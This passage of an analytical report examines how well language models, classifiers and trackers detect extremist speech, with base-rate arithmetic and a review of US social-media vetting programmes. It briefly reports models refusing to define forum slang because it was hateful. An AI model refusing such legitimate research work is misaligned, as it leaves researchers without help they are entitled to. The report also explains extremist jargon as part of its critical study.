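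Insider words on the Incels forum are also easier to spot because many share parts such as "-cel" and "-maxx". Without the words built from seven such parts, the best score for Incels fell to 71.0%. Detailed instructions added about 10 points to F1 on both forums. Adding example posts to the prompt made the models label more words as insider language, so they caught more of it but also raised more false alarms.

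Context helped much more when the model had to define a word. Llama 3.3 defined 44.7% of the Incels words correctly when it saw only the word and a short definition of insider language, and 90.3% when it also had full instructions and ten posts containing the word. For Stormfront, the best result was about 73.5%. de Kock and colleagues think that Stormfront's acronyms and symbols are harder to work out from context.

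A model can miss a threat by misinterpreting one word. Llama translated "going ER" in an Incels post as feeling extreme distress or rage, but on that forum it means committing a mass murder. In a few cases, models refused to define a word on the grounds that it was hateful. Developers often remove toxic text from training data to stop models from producing it, which may also make such text harder for the models to recognise.

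One remedy is further training on forum posts, which improved XLM-T's scores on COUNTER. The table gives macro-F1 out of 100 on COUNTER's two scales in English.

| Additional training data | Call for action | Radicalization level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64.6 | 56.4 |
| Incels | 68.1 | 59.6 |
| Stormfront | 63.8 | 59.6 |
| Both forums | 66.7 | 60.0 |

The gains were mostly 2 to 4 points, and Stormfront posts alone did not help with calls for action. The models did best, at 69.0 and 62.1, when they also learned a second task, such as predicting the post's ideology. The gains in French were smaller, as expected, because the forum posts are mostly in English.

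Such vocabulary changes quickly, so these gains will fade unless developers keep adding new posts. De Kock and colleagues used posts from 2018 to 2024 but did not measure how fast a model trained on older posts becomes outdated. A single expert labelled each forum's full word list and may have known recent slang better than older terms.

Insider vocabulary alone doesn't show whether a statement is extreme. Forum members also use it to discuss harmless subjects, and journalists and researchers use it to explain the forums. A classifier that learns to flag these words could therefore catch more threats but also flag more harmless posts.

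### Implied hostility and borderline texts

Hateful statements are harder to detect when the writer implies the insult, for example through irony or a stereotype. Hartmann and colleagues tested the commercial services on ToxiGen, a mostly machine-generated collection of implied hate. Perspective missed 75% of the hateful statements and Microsoft's service missed 64%. On a collection of short, explicit posts, Perspective missed only 21% of the hateful ones but wrongly flagged 42% of the harmless ones, while Microsoft's service missed 10% and wrongly flagged 61%.

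Perspective missed hateful statements in ToxiGen partly because of the threshold. Its AUC was 0.83, so it ranked the statements fairly well, and a lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful ones. The researchers also read a sample of the misses and judged 7% to 12% of them not to be hateful, so some of the labels may have been wrong.

The hardest texts to classify are those that present extreme ideas as reasonable, and they are often written to stay within platform rules. One of Mattheis's 30 documents was a text of this kind that aimed to make right-wing extremist ideas seem normal. Gemma flagged it under Berger's definition, but one example isn't enough to tell how often models catch similar texts.

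The UK's 2024 definition can cover such material, but officials would usually need a series of statements to judge the writer's aim. QinetiQ's raters judged each passage on its own, so they would probably have labelled a moderate-sounding one centrist. If the classifier also labelled it centrist, the test would count that as correct.

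## From statements to judgements about a person

The part of QinetiQ's system that turns a series of statements into an estimate about their author is the tracker.

### How the tracker works

Tracking algorithms were developed for sensor data such as radar signals. A radar measures an aircraft's position many times, with some error each time, and the algorithm estimates the aircraft's path from these measurements. Lane and colleagues track a person's "state of mind" in the same way, treating each statement as a noisy measurement of it. Noise is anything that makes a statement differ from the speaker's underlying outlook, even a change of subject.

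The tracker works on the two-dimensional LDA map, because tracking all 512 numbers of a text vector would be difficult. For each of the map's two axes, it estimates a position, a velocity and the uncertainty of each. The model assumes that someone drifting in one direction will keep going at roughly the same speed.

The algorithm is a Kalman filter, which repeats two steps:

- **Predict:** The filter moves the estimate forward to the date of the next statement and increases its uncertainty, because the person may have changed in the meantime.
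- **Update:** The filter compares the prediction with the new statement and moves the estimate part of the way towards it.

The gain K sets how far the estimate moves:

K = P / (P + R)

Here P is the variance (the uncertainty) of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement. The new estimate is the prediction plus K times the difference between the measurement and the prediction. The new variance is (1 − K) × P.

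This example uses a single axis, on which higher numbers mean more extreme, and ignores velocity. The prediction is 0 with variance 4, and the next statement is measured at 2, also with variance 4. The gain is 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5, so the new estimate is 1 and its variance is 2. Some time later, the predict step raises the variance from 2 to 3. Another statement is then measured at 4.5, again with variance 4. The gain is 3 / (3 + 4) = 3/7, so the estimate moves to 1 + 3/7 × 3.5 = 2.5 and the variance falls to about 1.7.

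In QinetiQ's model, the variance of the random drift added to the position grows with the cube of the time between statements, so a gap three times as long adds 27 times as much. A single angry post after a long silence can therefore move the track much further than the same post in a busy week.

Talat, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2025), in *Pathways to Radicalisation*, argue for following people over time because radicalisation is a process, which classifying single posts obscures. They recommend methods from mental health monitoring for finding turning points in a person's posts.

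They also describe conditions that would mislead a tracker. Extremist communities change their vocabulary quickly, move between platforms and communicate through videos, memes and podcasts as well as text. If a whole forum adopts new slang, its members' vectors may shift even though nobody has changed their mind. Forum rules also affect what people write. One incel forum lets members celebrate someone who has "gone ER" (committed a mass murder) but punishes them for announcing that they will do it themselves.

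### Bin Laden and al-Baghdadi

QinetiQ has published tracks for two people. Osama bin Laden's 2021 track starts in the extremist region of the map, moves towards the terrorist region after 2001 and then returns to the extremist region. Lane and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2023 with his English quotes and translated Arabic ones. His track stayed in the terrorist region, and his last quote, from 2011, moved it further in. The track for Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, also starts in the extremist region. It rises towards the terrorist region some time after his group broke with al-Qaeda in 2014.

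The two bin Laden tracks end differently because the team changed how it calculates R, the measurement noise. In 2021, R depended on the statement. A terrorist statement is strong evidence about the speaker, but a centrist statement is weak evidence because terrorists make those too. Even so, two non-terrorist statements at the end were enough to move bin Laden's track back to the extremist region.

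In 2023, R depended on the tracker's current estimate of the person. People in the terrorist region make all three kinds of statement, so any one statement from them is a noisy measurement, and it takes a much larger proportion of milder statements to downgrade them. This is appropriate for bin Laden, but it should make the tracker slow to downgrade someone it has wrongly placed in the terrorist region or someone who has given up the cause.

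Nobody has an independent record of either man's state of mind to compare with his track. Lane and colleagues had to use "manual data analysis and judgement" to set the rate at which minds change. They prefer the 2023 model because terrorists often make non-terrorist statements, which is a sensible reason but does not measure the model's error. Known events are an imperfect substitute, and they do not fit the early part of bin Laden's track well. Al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in 1998, killing more than 200 people, yet the track shows him turning to terrorist statements only after 2001.

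The examples are also easy because the team drew the map's regions using the full dataset, including bin Laden's quotes, and both men were notorious terrorists. A track for someone who spoke like an extremist for years and never became violent would be more informative. The team could also have tested whether the tracker predicts the position of a person's next statement better than a simple average of the earlier ones. That would test only how well it forecasts speech, but speech can at least be observed.

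### What one statement reveals about its speaker

In 2021, Lane and colleagues set the noise using the shares of each kind of statement made by the three types of speaker.

| Type of statement | Centrist people | Extremists | Terrorists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centrist | 99.3% | 58.4% | 22.0% |
| Extremist | 0.7% | 40.9% | 53.2% |
| Terrorist | 0% | 0.7% | 24.8% |

An analyst needs the reverse, the probability that a person is of each type given a statement they made. Bayes' rule calculates this by multiplying each type's share of the population by the rate at which that type makes such statements, then dividing by the total for all types. The next table applies this to one extremist statement, first using the shares of people in QinetiQ's data and then using an invented population in which 1 person in 10,000 is a terrorist and 1 in 1,000 an extremist.

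| Speaker | Rate of extremist statements | Share in QinetiQ's data | Share × rate | Share in invented population | Share × rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centrist | 0.007 | 0.813 | 0.0057 | 0.9989 | 0.006992 |
| Extremist | 0.409 | 0.083 | 0.0339 | 0.001 | 0.000409 |
| Terrorist | 0.532 | 0.104 | 0.0553 | 0.0001 | 0.000053 |
| Total | | 1 | 0.0950 | 1 | 0.007454 |

In QinetiQ's data, the speaker is a terrorist with probability 0.0553 / 0.0950, or 58%. In the invented population, the probability is 0.000053 / 0.007454, or 0.7%, and the speaker is a centrist with probability 94%. The statement raises the probability that the speaker is a terrorist about 70-fold, from 0.01%, but the speaker is still almost certainly not a terrorist.

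The 0.7% depends heavily on how often ordinary people make extremist statements. QinetiQ's rate for centrist people comes from only about four quotes, mostly from a group of politicians. The probability of terrorism would be 3.6% if the true rate were 0.1%, and 0.3% if it were 2%. The calculation also assumes that every label is correct, but the classifier's mistakes would lower the probability when a system screens many people.

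An analyst can learn much more about a person from several statements than from one, which is the best argument for a tracker. If someone in the invented population makes three extremist statements, and each is independent evidence, the probability that the speaker is a centrist falls from 94% to 0.4%. The probability that the speaker is an extremist becomes 82%, and that the speaker is a terrorist 18%. Real statements are less independent, since someone who makes one extremist statement is likely to make another, so the real change would be smaller.

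However, extremist statements do little to distinguish terrorists from other extremists. Terrorists make them only 1.3 times as often, so even on these generous assumptions, a person would have to make nine in a row before they were more likely to be a terrorist than another kind of extremist.

Terrorist statements separate the two groups better, but not by as much as the table suggests. The table gives centrist people a rate of exactly zero, so under Bayes' rule nobody who makes such a statement can be centrist. In the invented population, one terrorist statement would then mean a 78% probability of terrorism. But finding none in somewhat under 600 quotes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%. If just one in 10,000 statements by centrist people were labelled terrorist, perhaps because of a joke or a song lyric, the 78% would fall to 19%.

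The 2023 table goes further, because it also gives extremists a zero rate of terrorist statements. Under these rates, a single terrorist statement makes it certain that the speaker is a terrorist, however rare terrorists are. This certainty comes from the small sample. The usual remedy is to add a small number to every count so that no estimated rate is zero.

The 2023 table also contains a misprint. It gives the rate of extremist statements by centrist people as 0.168, but the rates for each type of person must add up to 1, and 0.983 + 0.168 is 1.151. The figure should be about 0.017, which also fits the paper's second table, where Lane and colleagues reverse the calculation. With the printed figure, the probability that someone who made an extremist statement is a terrorist would be 30%, instead of the paper's 62%. The misprint does not affect the tracks, because the tracker's equations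 do not use that number.

Between the two studies, extremists' share of centrist statements fell from 58% to 29%, and terrorists' share of terrorist statements fell from 25% to 17%. The data include so few extremists and terrorists that adding a few people or quotes can change any of these probabilities substantially.

### MPs' statements and their votes

Even a perfect estimate of someone's outlook helps prevent attacks only if outlook is related to action. QinetiQ could not test this relationship on terrorism, so it used 610 MPs' statements and votes on Brexit.

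Each MP's score was based on 24 votes between June 2016 and March 2019. It was the number of times the MP voted for EU membership minus the number of times they voted against it, divided by the number of votes they could have taken part in. An MP who voted for membership 18 times and against it 6 times would score +0.5. MPs who made more pro-Brexit statements tended to have lower scores, and Lane and colleagues describe the correlation as strong.

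The team also built statistical models that predicted each MP's votes from attitude, emotional language, estimated personality, topics of speech and the influence of party leaders and colleagues. Based on Danish research on voting, the team first assumed that motivation would matter most. After training, however, social influence had more weight, which the model defined through party membership. The best model's predictions of the share of votes for Brexit were typically off by about 18 percentage points. The published comparison doesn't include a rule that uses only the MP's party, so it's unclear how much the statements improved the predictions.

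The test shows that statements can be related to behaviour that someone else has recorded, which the tracks do not show. But it is weak evidence about terrorism, because MPs vote often and in public, and their speeches frequently explain their votes. The statements and votes also come from overlapping periods, so the correlation doesn't show that statements predict later votes. Lane and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship will vary with context and that they have not tested the influence of groups outside politics.

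### Radical opinion and radical action

The psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, argue that opinion and action need separate explanations. They describe two pyramids, each with most people at the bottom:

| Level | Opinion | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top | Feels a personal duty to use violence | Terrorist: attacks civilians |
| Third | Justifies violence for the cause | Radical: acts illegally |
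| Second | Supports the cause but not violence | Activist: acts legally |
| Bottom | Does not care about the cause | Does nothing |

People can skip levels in either pyramid, and a high position in one does not imply a high position in the other. McCauley and Moskalenko cite polls in which at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain said that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified. They estimate that this is about 50,000 adults in each country, compared with perhaps hundreds who had taken part in jihadist violence. They conclude that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them.

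Some people without radical ideas also join violent groups, out of love for a friend or relative, for status, or to escape personal problems. A classifier of extreme statements would have nothing to detect in such people before they joined.

Opinions could still help to narrow a search. If every attacker came from the 5% who justified suicide bombing, knowing everyone's opinion would cut the number of people to search by 95%. McCauley and Moskalenko also describe Humam al-Balawi, who promoted jihad online for months but did nothing violent until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. He then blew himself up at a CIA base in Afghanistan. A statement classifier would probably have flagged him, but his posts didn't show that he would soon have the means and opportunity to attack. McCauley and Moskalenko think means and opportunity may explain more than motivation does about why so few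 radicals act.

They also discuss lone attackers whose sympathy for victims drives them to violence. They accept that these attackers challenge their model, because radical opinion may lead them more directly to action, but they are rare. The rival ABC model of radicalisation also separates opinion from action, as McCauley (2020) notes in *The ABC Model*.

### Violent and non-violent extremists online

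The most useful studies for QinetiQ's purpose compare extremists who became violent with extremists who did not. Scrivens and Chermak (2025), in *Understanding the Online Posting Behaviours of Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremists*, review several years of their own research, mostly on Stormfront. Violent users posted much less than non-violent ones. Their posts also contained less extremist ideological content and fewer calls for violence.

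Scrivens and Chermak suggest that the prolific non-violent users see themselves as ideologues who supply ideas to others, while violent users keep a low profile to avoid the police. A tracker would therefore have the most data on the people least likely to attack, and its estimates for those most likely to attack would be very uncertain.

There are exceptions. On the busiest 1% of posting days, calls for violence made up a larger share of violent users' posts than on other days. One group of violent users posted little, but much of what they wrote encouraged violence, and they became more active just before they stopped posting. A system that follows people over time might pick up such a change.

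Scrivens and Chermak advise analysts to worry less about frequent posters and more about people who post rarely. This advice is reasonable when comparing known extremists, but most members of any large forum post rarely, so looking for infrequent posters is a poor way to find the violent ones. The samples are also small. One of their studies covered 99 users, and the data don't include the dates of users' violent acts, so the researchers can't tell which posts came before the violence.

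Brown, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Online Signals of Extremist Mobilization*, had better information about timing and offer the strongest evidence that words can signal later acts. They identified 139 right-wing extremists convicted between 2015 and 2021, of whom 135 had used social media. They could match only 26 to accounts on Iron March, Gab and Discord, and compared those 26 with 48 right-wing extremists who had no terrorism-related convictions. A researcher categorised every post by ten users from each group without knowing which group the author belonged to.

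| Content | Posts by convicted users | Posts by other users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons | 0.77% | 0.06% |
| Action offline | 0.81% | 0.28% |
| Threats of violence | 0.30% | 0.11% |
| Advice on security and operations | 1.56% | 1.10% |
| Hateful content | 3.71% | 2.38% |
| Debate within the group | 7.13% | 7.12% |
| Inciting others to violence | 0.28% | 0.32% |

Convicted users were much more likely to write about weapons and practical action, but no more likely to debate ideology or to incite others. Brown and colleagues concluded that preparation is a better signal than belief. This fits the Stormfront research fairly well, because calling on others to fight and preparing to fight are different activities. The evidence on hate speech is less clear, because convicted users posted more of it in this sample, but in a statistical model of all 74 users, more hate speech was associated with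 a lower likelihood of conviction.

That model averaged ten posts at a time and used their topics, length and punctuation. Unlike QinetiQ, Brown and colleagues put all of a user's posts in either the training data or the test data. The best AUC was 0.71 and the best balanced accuracy was 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. Topics alone gave an AUC of only about 0.6, so much of the model's performance came from length and punctuation.

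Part of that signal may come from the model learning to recognise the platform. Convicted users wrote 91% of the Iron March posts in the data but only 10% of the Discord posts. Iron March was a forum, while Discord is a chat service, where messages are usually shorter. Some of the convictions were also for making threats or distributing harmful content, which are offences committed with words, and ten were for murder or violent assault.

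These results suggest that QinetiQ's extremist label, which covers opposition to democracy and other values, is the wrong target for predicting violence. Its terrorist label is a better target because it includes a willingness to kill. But the examples of it are mostly public statements by famous terrorists, which are unlikely to resemble a chat about buying ammunition.

### Identity fusion

Another group of researchers looks for identity fusion, a psychological state that may lead to violence, whatever the ideology. People in this state align so strongly with a group that they can hardly separate it from themselves. The Oxford researchers Harvey Whitehouse and Julia Ebner told Research Live, a market research publication, that these people use family words for their group, such as "brothers" or "motherland". The researchers consider the risk highest when this language appears together with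 the belief that the group's existence is under threat. Dehumanising language and approval of violence are further signs.

This approach is strong because it does not depend on a particular ideology or on open threats, which may be jokes. Whitehouse's team has studied fusion and threat in groups as varied as Libyan insurgents and Brazilian football fans. Whitehouse and Ebner presented their work to more than 200 staff of Germany's domestic intelligence agency and say that some agencies and companies have begun to use it.

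They also acknowledge that they developed the language markers from manifestos, which differ from online chat, and that they had to remove false positives by hand. They add that their language research has used only English, and that incel attackers may not fit the model because they are often loners.

*Language Predicts Identity Fusion Across Cultures and Reveals Divergent Pathways to Violence* (Wright, Lane and Shults, 2026) is much more critical of Ebner's method. (This Lane is not the QinetiQ researcher.) Wright and colleagues argue that the method does not validly measure fusion or the risk of violence. Its developers tested it on the same manifestos they had derived its features from, and Wright and colleagues say it does no better than chance without the manual filtering.

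Their alternative, CLIFS, includes a language model that estimates how easily words for the group could replace "I" or "me" in a text, and how easily "I" or "me" could replace words for the group. The score is high only if both substitutions are plausible. Wright and colleagues tested it on people who had completed a standard questionnaire on fusion. For written accounts of religious experiences from Britain and Singapore, the rank correlation between CLIFS and the questionnaire was 0.31 to 0.55, and was highest for the longest texts, of which there were only 20 or so. For interviews with 33 churchgoers in Singapore, it was 0.31 to 0.37. The Ebner measure of fusion showed no significant correlation in any of these tests.

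CLIFS therefore measures fusion to some extent, but these tests can't show that it predicts violence. The participants were ordinary religious people, so a high score in this group would be no reason for suspicion. Wright and colleagues also applied CLIFS to 18 extremist texts, including Anders Breivik's manifesto and *Mein Kampf*. They expected attackers with personal grievances to show less fusion than ideologues, but the two groups scored about the same. None of the texts were by moderate writers or peaceful activists, so the results can't show whether high scores are typical of violent people or of anyone who writes passionately about a cause.

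Wright and colleagues cite an earlier study, also led by Wright, in which replacing Ebner's fusion measure with CLIFS improved violence prediction by more than 240%. However, a large percentage gain is easy to achieve when the starting point is close to chance. CulturePulse funded the 2026 paper, and all three researchers work there, two of them as co-founders.

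## Screening large numbers of people for a rare threat

To find people who are not yet under suspicion, QinetiQ's system would have to scan statements by a great many people who have nothing to do with terrorism. Any of those statements could cause a false alarm, so the false positive rate would matter far more than it did in the tests.

### One right alert in 500

Suppose analysts run QinetiQ's terrorism classifier on a million statements, 100 of them terrorist, and it matches its English test scores of 97% recall and a 5% false positive rate. It would catch 97 of the 100 terrorist statements, but it would also wrongly flag 5% of the other 999,900, or 49,995 statements. Only about one in 500 of its 50,092 alerts would be correct.

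The general formula is

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

where r is recall, f is the false positive rate and b is the base rate, the share of all statements that are terrorist. In the example, b is 0.0001. The table keeps the same classifier and changes only the base rate.

| Terrorist statements per million | Caught | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 970 | 49,950 | about 1 in 50 |
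| 250 | 243 | 49,988 | about 1 in 210 |
| 100 | 97 | 49,995 | about 1 in 520 |
| 10 | 10 | 50,000 | about 1 in 5,200 |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row because nearly all the statements are always harmless. The second row uses the rate of violent hate speech on Twitter from the 2026 study of moderation. Terrorist statements may well be rarer.

Lowering the threshold would make the alerts less reliable. Lane and colleagues needed a 10% false positive rate to catch every terrorist quote. At that rate, the classifier would find the three statements it had missed but raise another 49,995 false alarms, about 16,700 for each extra statement found, and one alert in 1,000 would be correct.

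For half the alerts to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, some 500 times lower than the published rate. QinetiQ's data contain only 811 non-terrorist quotes, too few to demonstrate such a low rate however good the classifier was. Even if the classifier had flagged none of them, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.37%, or 3,700 false alarms per million statements. To show a rate below 0.01%, a team would need to test about 30,000 harmless statements without a single false alarm.

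### Why errors pile up on the same people

If a classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless statements and its errors are independent, someone who makes 20 harmless statements has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of setting off at least one alert. With 100 statements, the chance is over 99%.

The errors are not independent, because they depend on the writer as well as the statement. A reporter who covers wars keeps mentioning attacks, and a devout believer keeps using religious words. The classifier flags such people repeatedly, while it may never flag someone who posts about gardening. If it flagged everything by 5% of people and nothing by anyone else, its false positive rate would still be 5%, but only 5% of people would ever get an alert.

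Real errors probably lie between these extremes. If the classifier wrongly flags 32% of statements from a tenth of people and 2% of statements from everyone else, the average is again 5%. After 20 statements each, about 40% of people would have been wrongly flagged at least once, and that tenth would account for almost two-thirds of false alarms.

An obvious remedy is to act only on people with several alerts. With independent errors, requiring at least three alerts in 20 statements would cut the share of harmless people flagged from 64% to under 8%. In the uneven example, the share falls only to about 10%, and 94% of those people belong to the unlucky tenth. An analyst would treat the three alerts as separate evidence, although they repeat the same mistake. QinetiQ's tracker has the same weakness. The groups whose vocabulary the classifier mislabels as extremist would face nearly all the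 scrutiny.

### The Home Office classifier

In February 2018 the British government announced a classifier that detects Islamic State's video and audio propaganda, with a false positive rate a thousand times lower than QinetiQ's. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, developed it with the company ASI Data Science, now called Faculty.

*Flagging extremist content online* (2018), published by the classifier's developer, Faculty, reports a recall of 94% and a false positive rate of 0.005%. A site that receives 5 million uploads a day would get about 250 false alarms a day, which the company considers few enough for one analyst to check, though that allows under two minutes per video in an eight-hour day. At the same rates, a million files containing 100 pieces of propaganda would produce 94 correct alerts and 50 false alarms, so about two alerts in three would be right.

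Faculty chose this threshold because it reasoned that, given how much harmless material people upload, even a small percentage of false alarms would "quickly overwhelm and discredit the system". It accepted that the classifier would miss 6% of the propaganda. QinetiQ reported the opposite end of the trade-off, where a system misses nothing but raises more false alarms.

The figures come from a test on about 100,000 files that the developer had not used for training. At a rate of 0.005%, that means at most about five false alarms. With so few, the true number on a site with 5 million daily uploads could plausibly be anywhere from 80 to 580 a day. The company also chose the threshold using results on the same files, which tends to make the score look slightly better than it should. These doubts are modest, since even 580 is far below the 250,000 false alarms that QinetiQ's 5% rate would produce.

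The government described the tool less carefully than its developer did. The Home Office's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online* says that the tool detects 94% of Daesh propaganda "with 99.995% accuracy", although the 99.995% figure covers only harmless files. It adds that only 50 in a million randomly chosen videos would need human review, but this leaves out any genuine propaganda among the million.

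### Why known propaganda is an easier target

Islamic State's videos came from one organisation, which repeated its flags, chants and editing style so that viewers would recognise its work. The Home Office had over 1,000 of these videos to train its model on. The model combines several signals from the pictures and sound, whereas a written sentence offers only a few dozen words.

Islamic State propaganda videos are also easier to label than extremist sentences, because the label depends mostly on who made the video, and people can usually find that out. Whether a sentence is extremist depends on the definition and the rater, as the low agreement on COUNTER's posts showed.

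Finally, the harmless material is easier to distinguish from propaganda, since most random uploads are things like football clips and music videos. The hard cases are news reports and documentaries that include the group's footage. They make up a small part of all uploads, so the classifier could get many of them wrong and still pass 99.995% of harmless files overall. The published figures don't show how often it misclassified them.

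This accuracy requires a narrow target. A tool trained on one group's videos can't be expected to recognise another group's, and it is of little use against a lone writer on a forum. The same trade-off exists in text. Software can find copies of a known manifesto with very few errors, but it would miss a newly written threat.

### Ranking material for analysts

The classifier is a large improvement on having none, even though only about one alert in 500 is right. An analyst who reads the 50,092 flagged statements finds 97 of the 100 terrorist ones, while the same number of statements chosen at random would contain about five. The classifier reduces the reading by 95% but misses three terrorist statements.

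The rarity of the threat is the best argument for using such a classifier to rank material. Analysts can read from the top of the list until they run out of time, without assuming that any particular alert is right. A wrong alert then wastes a few seconds of an analyst's time. But if the alert itself decides who loses a visa or gets a visit from the police, the person who made a harmless statement suffers for the mistake.

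Analysts would still need 417 hours to read 50,092 alerts at 30 seconds each. That is 52 eight-hour working days, or more than four hours for each terrorist statement found. In the process, they would read almost 50,000 harmless statements by people who had done nothing to attract attention.

The base-rate problem remains even after human review. Suppose a reviewer recognises 90% of the terrorist statements and wrongly confirms only 1% of the harmless ones, which would be very good given how often raters disagree. The confirmed alerts would then include 87 genuine cases and 500 false ones, so only about 15% would be correct. A second reviewer who reads the same text will probably make some of the same mistakes. At that stage, analysts need a different kind of evidence, such as signs of practical preparation.

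Lane and colleagues also suggest combining data from whole groups or populations to look for general shifts in sentiment. This avoids judging individuals and might work for opinions that many people hold, but it would not work for terrorist statements. If their number in the example doubled from 100 to 200 per million, the classifier would raise about 92 more alerts, from 50,092 to 50,184. Chance alone makes the total vary by about 200 between samples of one million statements.

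They also suggest looking for correlations between people's statements. If one member of a group changes their views before the others do, that person may be a key influencer. But people in the same group often share a vocabulary, so the classifier would tend to make the same mistakes about all of them. A new topic of conversation could then look like one member leading the rest towards extremism.

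### The first American pilots

The United States has been trying to screen real applicants' social media for longer than most countries, and its early record is public. After the attack in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, 25 senators asked the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to expand its checks of visa applicants' social media. DHS set up a task force, and its agencies began testing automated tools.

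The department's inspector general examined these tests in *DHS' Pilots for Social Media Screening Need Increased Rigor* (2017). U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides on refugee status and other immigration benefits, began its first pilot in December 2015 to see whether an automated search tool could find useful information about applicants. The pilot found that the people it screened had little presence on the platforms the tool could search. Because USCIS had not defined what would count as success, nobody could say whether this was a good or a bad result.

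A second pilot, in April 2016, used a tool from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Applicants volunteered their usernames. USCIS concluded that the tool was not viable for automated screening and that manual review was better at identifying accounts. The tool sometimes returned accounts that did not belong to the applicants, so officers had to check its results by hand. USCIS called this low "match confidence" but had set no benchmark for how much confidence would be enough.

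That finding adds a source of error that QinetiQ's studies did not have. Wikiquote gives the speaker's name beside every quote, while a screening agency must first work out which account belongs to whom. If the match is wrong, even a perfect classifier's result will be applied to the wrong person.

In a third pilot, which began in August 2016, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) tested a different tool that would screen people when they applied for a visa and continue to monitor them afterwards. The agency had chosen some measurable criteria but had no plan to use them to judge the pilot. DHS OIG, the inspector general's office, couldn't review policies and procedures for the pilots because the agencies hadn't written any.

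The department accepted DHS OIG's single recommendation, to evaluate the pilots against clear standards. It pointed out in its defence that, when the task force began, neither the government nor private companies had the means to screen social media on a large scale. USCIS's draft *Review of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency 2.0 Social Media Pilot* (2016) likewise presents the pilot as a test of feasibility. A feasibility test need not measure accuracy, but the department planned to base a department-wide programme on the results. DHS OIG left its recommendation open until the department could document its standards.

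The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, later obtained internal documents and reported that vetting by USCIS had produced few or no results, even though the agency considered its threshold for flagging a post to be low. According to one document, officers would need training and clear guidance to tell which posts might be a national security concern. The agency may have flagged few posts because the threat is rare or because it can't find the right accounts, and it is hard to tell which without a count of what it missed.

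### A plan to predict intentions

In the summer of 2017, under the name Extreme Vetting Initiative, ICE asked companies for software that would continuously search the internet and estimate how likely an applicant was to become "a positively contributing member of society" and whether they intended to commit crimes or terrorist acts. In a letter held by the Brennan Center, civil society groups quoted these aims and called the plan a threat to freedom of speech and assembly.

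*The National Vetting Enterprise* (Sharma, 2019) describes PATRIOT, an automated system that ICE already had for checking each visa applicant against government databases. It returned a red or green result by fixed rules, and an officer always reviewed the result. The new system would also have returned red or green, but it would have used machine learning and material from blogs, social media, academic websites and the press.

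An accuracy figure for ICE's plan would have meant little, because there was nothing to check it against. A classifier needs examples of what it is meant to find, but very few visa holders have carried out attacks, and no record exists of who became a positively contributing member of society. According to Privacy International's *US Immigration and Customs Enforcement abandons machine learning to identify terrorists*, ICE expected the software to flag at least 10,000 people a year. Such a quota sets the number of alerts regardless of how many threats there are. If ten of those 10,000 people were dangerous, which would be a lot, the other 9,990 investigations would be of people who were not.

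More than 50 technologists wrote to oppose ICE's plan. Sharma reports that they doubted an algorithm could make such judgements accurately or ethically. Members of Congress objected too. ICE withdrew its request for machine learning in May 2018, saying it had found no "out of the box" product that could do the job, and did not respond to the critics' arguments. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said the automated searches would never have been effective (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Thompson Statement on ICE Abandoning its Extreme Vetting Program*, 2018).

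ICE continued the monitoring but replaced the software with people. It awarded General Dynamics, a defence contractor, $113 million to supply and manage 180 analysts, who would check the social media of people the department had already identified as leads. At 10,000 cases a year, each analyst would have about one a week. This way of screening is much more defensible, because the leads come from other evidence and threats are presumably more common among them than in the whole population.

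### Visa holders' posts since 2025

Language models have since made it easier to read text on a very large scale. In March 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the State Department was starting "Catch and Revoke", a programme that would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. Officials were looking for sympathy with Hamas or other designated terrorist groups after the 7 October 2023 attack on Israel. A post that appeared to endorse the attack could be grounds for revoking a visa.

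A senior official told Axios that a department that takes national security seriously would be negligent to ignore publicly available information. Abed Ayoub, head of the American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee, objected that the government was "policing speech and using faulty technology". Axios gave no error rate for the tools.

Approval of an attack is a much broader criterion than QinetiQ's terrorist label. More people will meet it, so a larger share of the programme's alerts will be correct by that criterion. But the criterion is an opinion, and most people who hold radical opinions never act on them. A model must also distinguish support for Hamas from support for Palestinians and from news about either, and classifiers handle this kind of distinction worst.

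In October 2025 three labour unions sued the State Department and DHS. Other plaintiffs had challenged individual visa revocations, but a lawyer for the unions told The Intercept (2025) that theirs was the first case against the surveillance itself. The details that follow are allegations from UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), which takes its short name from the United Auto Workers, one of the unions. They say that:

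- DHS analysts search noncitizens' posts with automated tools and send reports on some of them to the State Department, where officials decide whether to revoke a visa.
- The tools are powerful enough to process the online activity of all 55 million people who hold US visas.
- The views that the government looks for include criticism of the United States, of Israel and of the Trump administration, and officials label many of them support for terrorism.
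- Union members have deleted accounts, stopped posting and avoided union events for fear of the consequences.

Mandatory checks have spread at the same time. According to the unions, the State Department tested closer vetting on visa applicants bound for Harvard in May 2025. It extended the checks in June to everyone applying for a student or exchange visa, and in December to skilled workers on H-1B visas and their families. USCIS runs similar checks on applicants for work permits and green cards.

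The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens* describes a "Tiger Team" of DHS analysts whose task, according to the unions, was to compile a factual record on people who expressed disfavoured views. So even in the critics' version, people still read the posts, and automation decides whose posts they read.

The unions cite an estimate of 1.5 million foreign students in the United States. A tool that wrongly flagged only 1% of them would flag about 15,000 innocent people. If 150 of the students were real threats and the tool caught every one, about 1% of the people it flagged would be threats.

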